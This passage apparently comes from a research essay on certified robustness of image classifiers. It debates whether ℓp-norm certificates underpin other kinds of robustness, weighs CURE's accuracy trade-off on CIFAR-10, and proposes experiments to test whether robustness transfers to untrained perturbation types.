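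Mangal and colleagues further call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" of other kinds of robustness, a phrase that Jiang and colleagues repeat to explain CURE's results. It can mean three things:

1. Verifiers for rotations reuse the tools of norm certification, with a ball of angles in place of a ball of pixel changes. This requires a new certificate and does not extend an existing one.
2. Some certificates for transformations are assembled from pixel-norm certificates, like the ℓ2 balls that Li and colleagues place around hundreds of rotated copies. Here a better ℓ2 certificate directly improves the result for rotations.
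3. Training for norms improves robustness to other changes without any further work. CURE's results are evidence for this claim, but they are mixed.

The loss of accuracy on unmodified images is also in dispute. On CIFAR-10, CURE-Scratch classifies about half of these images correctly, so its users would face a high error rate even without an attack. Mangal and colleagues reply that the trade-off need not be permanent, citing a result by Leino that applies when images with different labels are at least 2ε apart. In that case, some function classifies all of them correctly, and each input's distance to the decision boundary equals the function's margin there divided by its Lipschitz constant, so a single division certifies it exactly. The result does not show that training can find such a function, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that learning it takes extra capacity. The result also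 concerns only one norm, so a function that is easy to certify for ℓ2 may still be hard to certify for ℓ∞.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Testing whether robustness transfers to unlisted attacks would require varying the list of training perturbations and keeping everything else fixed. One could train the same architecture for ℓ∞ alone at several budgets, then for two norms, three norms and a perceptual distance, and compare the networks at equal accuracy on unmodified images. The perturbation types used for testing should be fixed before training begins. For each type, one would report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, since the zeros of the ℓ2 network show that a certificate alone can mislead. The main score should be the result for the worst type, not the average. If robustness to the held-out types rose with each added norm and exceeded what the best ℓ∞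 budget achieves, certifying a longer list would offer some protection beyond the list. If the best ℓ∞ budget did as well, the extra norms would help only against the attacks they describe.

The critics' claim is about how attackers behave, so no experiment on CIFAR-10 can settle it. Testing it would require images that people actually used to evade deployed systems, such as ad blockers or content filters, together with the originals. One could then measure the share of successful evasions that lie inside a union whose budgets current methods can certify. A share near zero would support the critics, but only under current conditions. Attackers use whatever is easiest, so someone who now crops an image or covers part of it may turn to faint noise once the filter withstands those changes.
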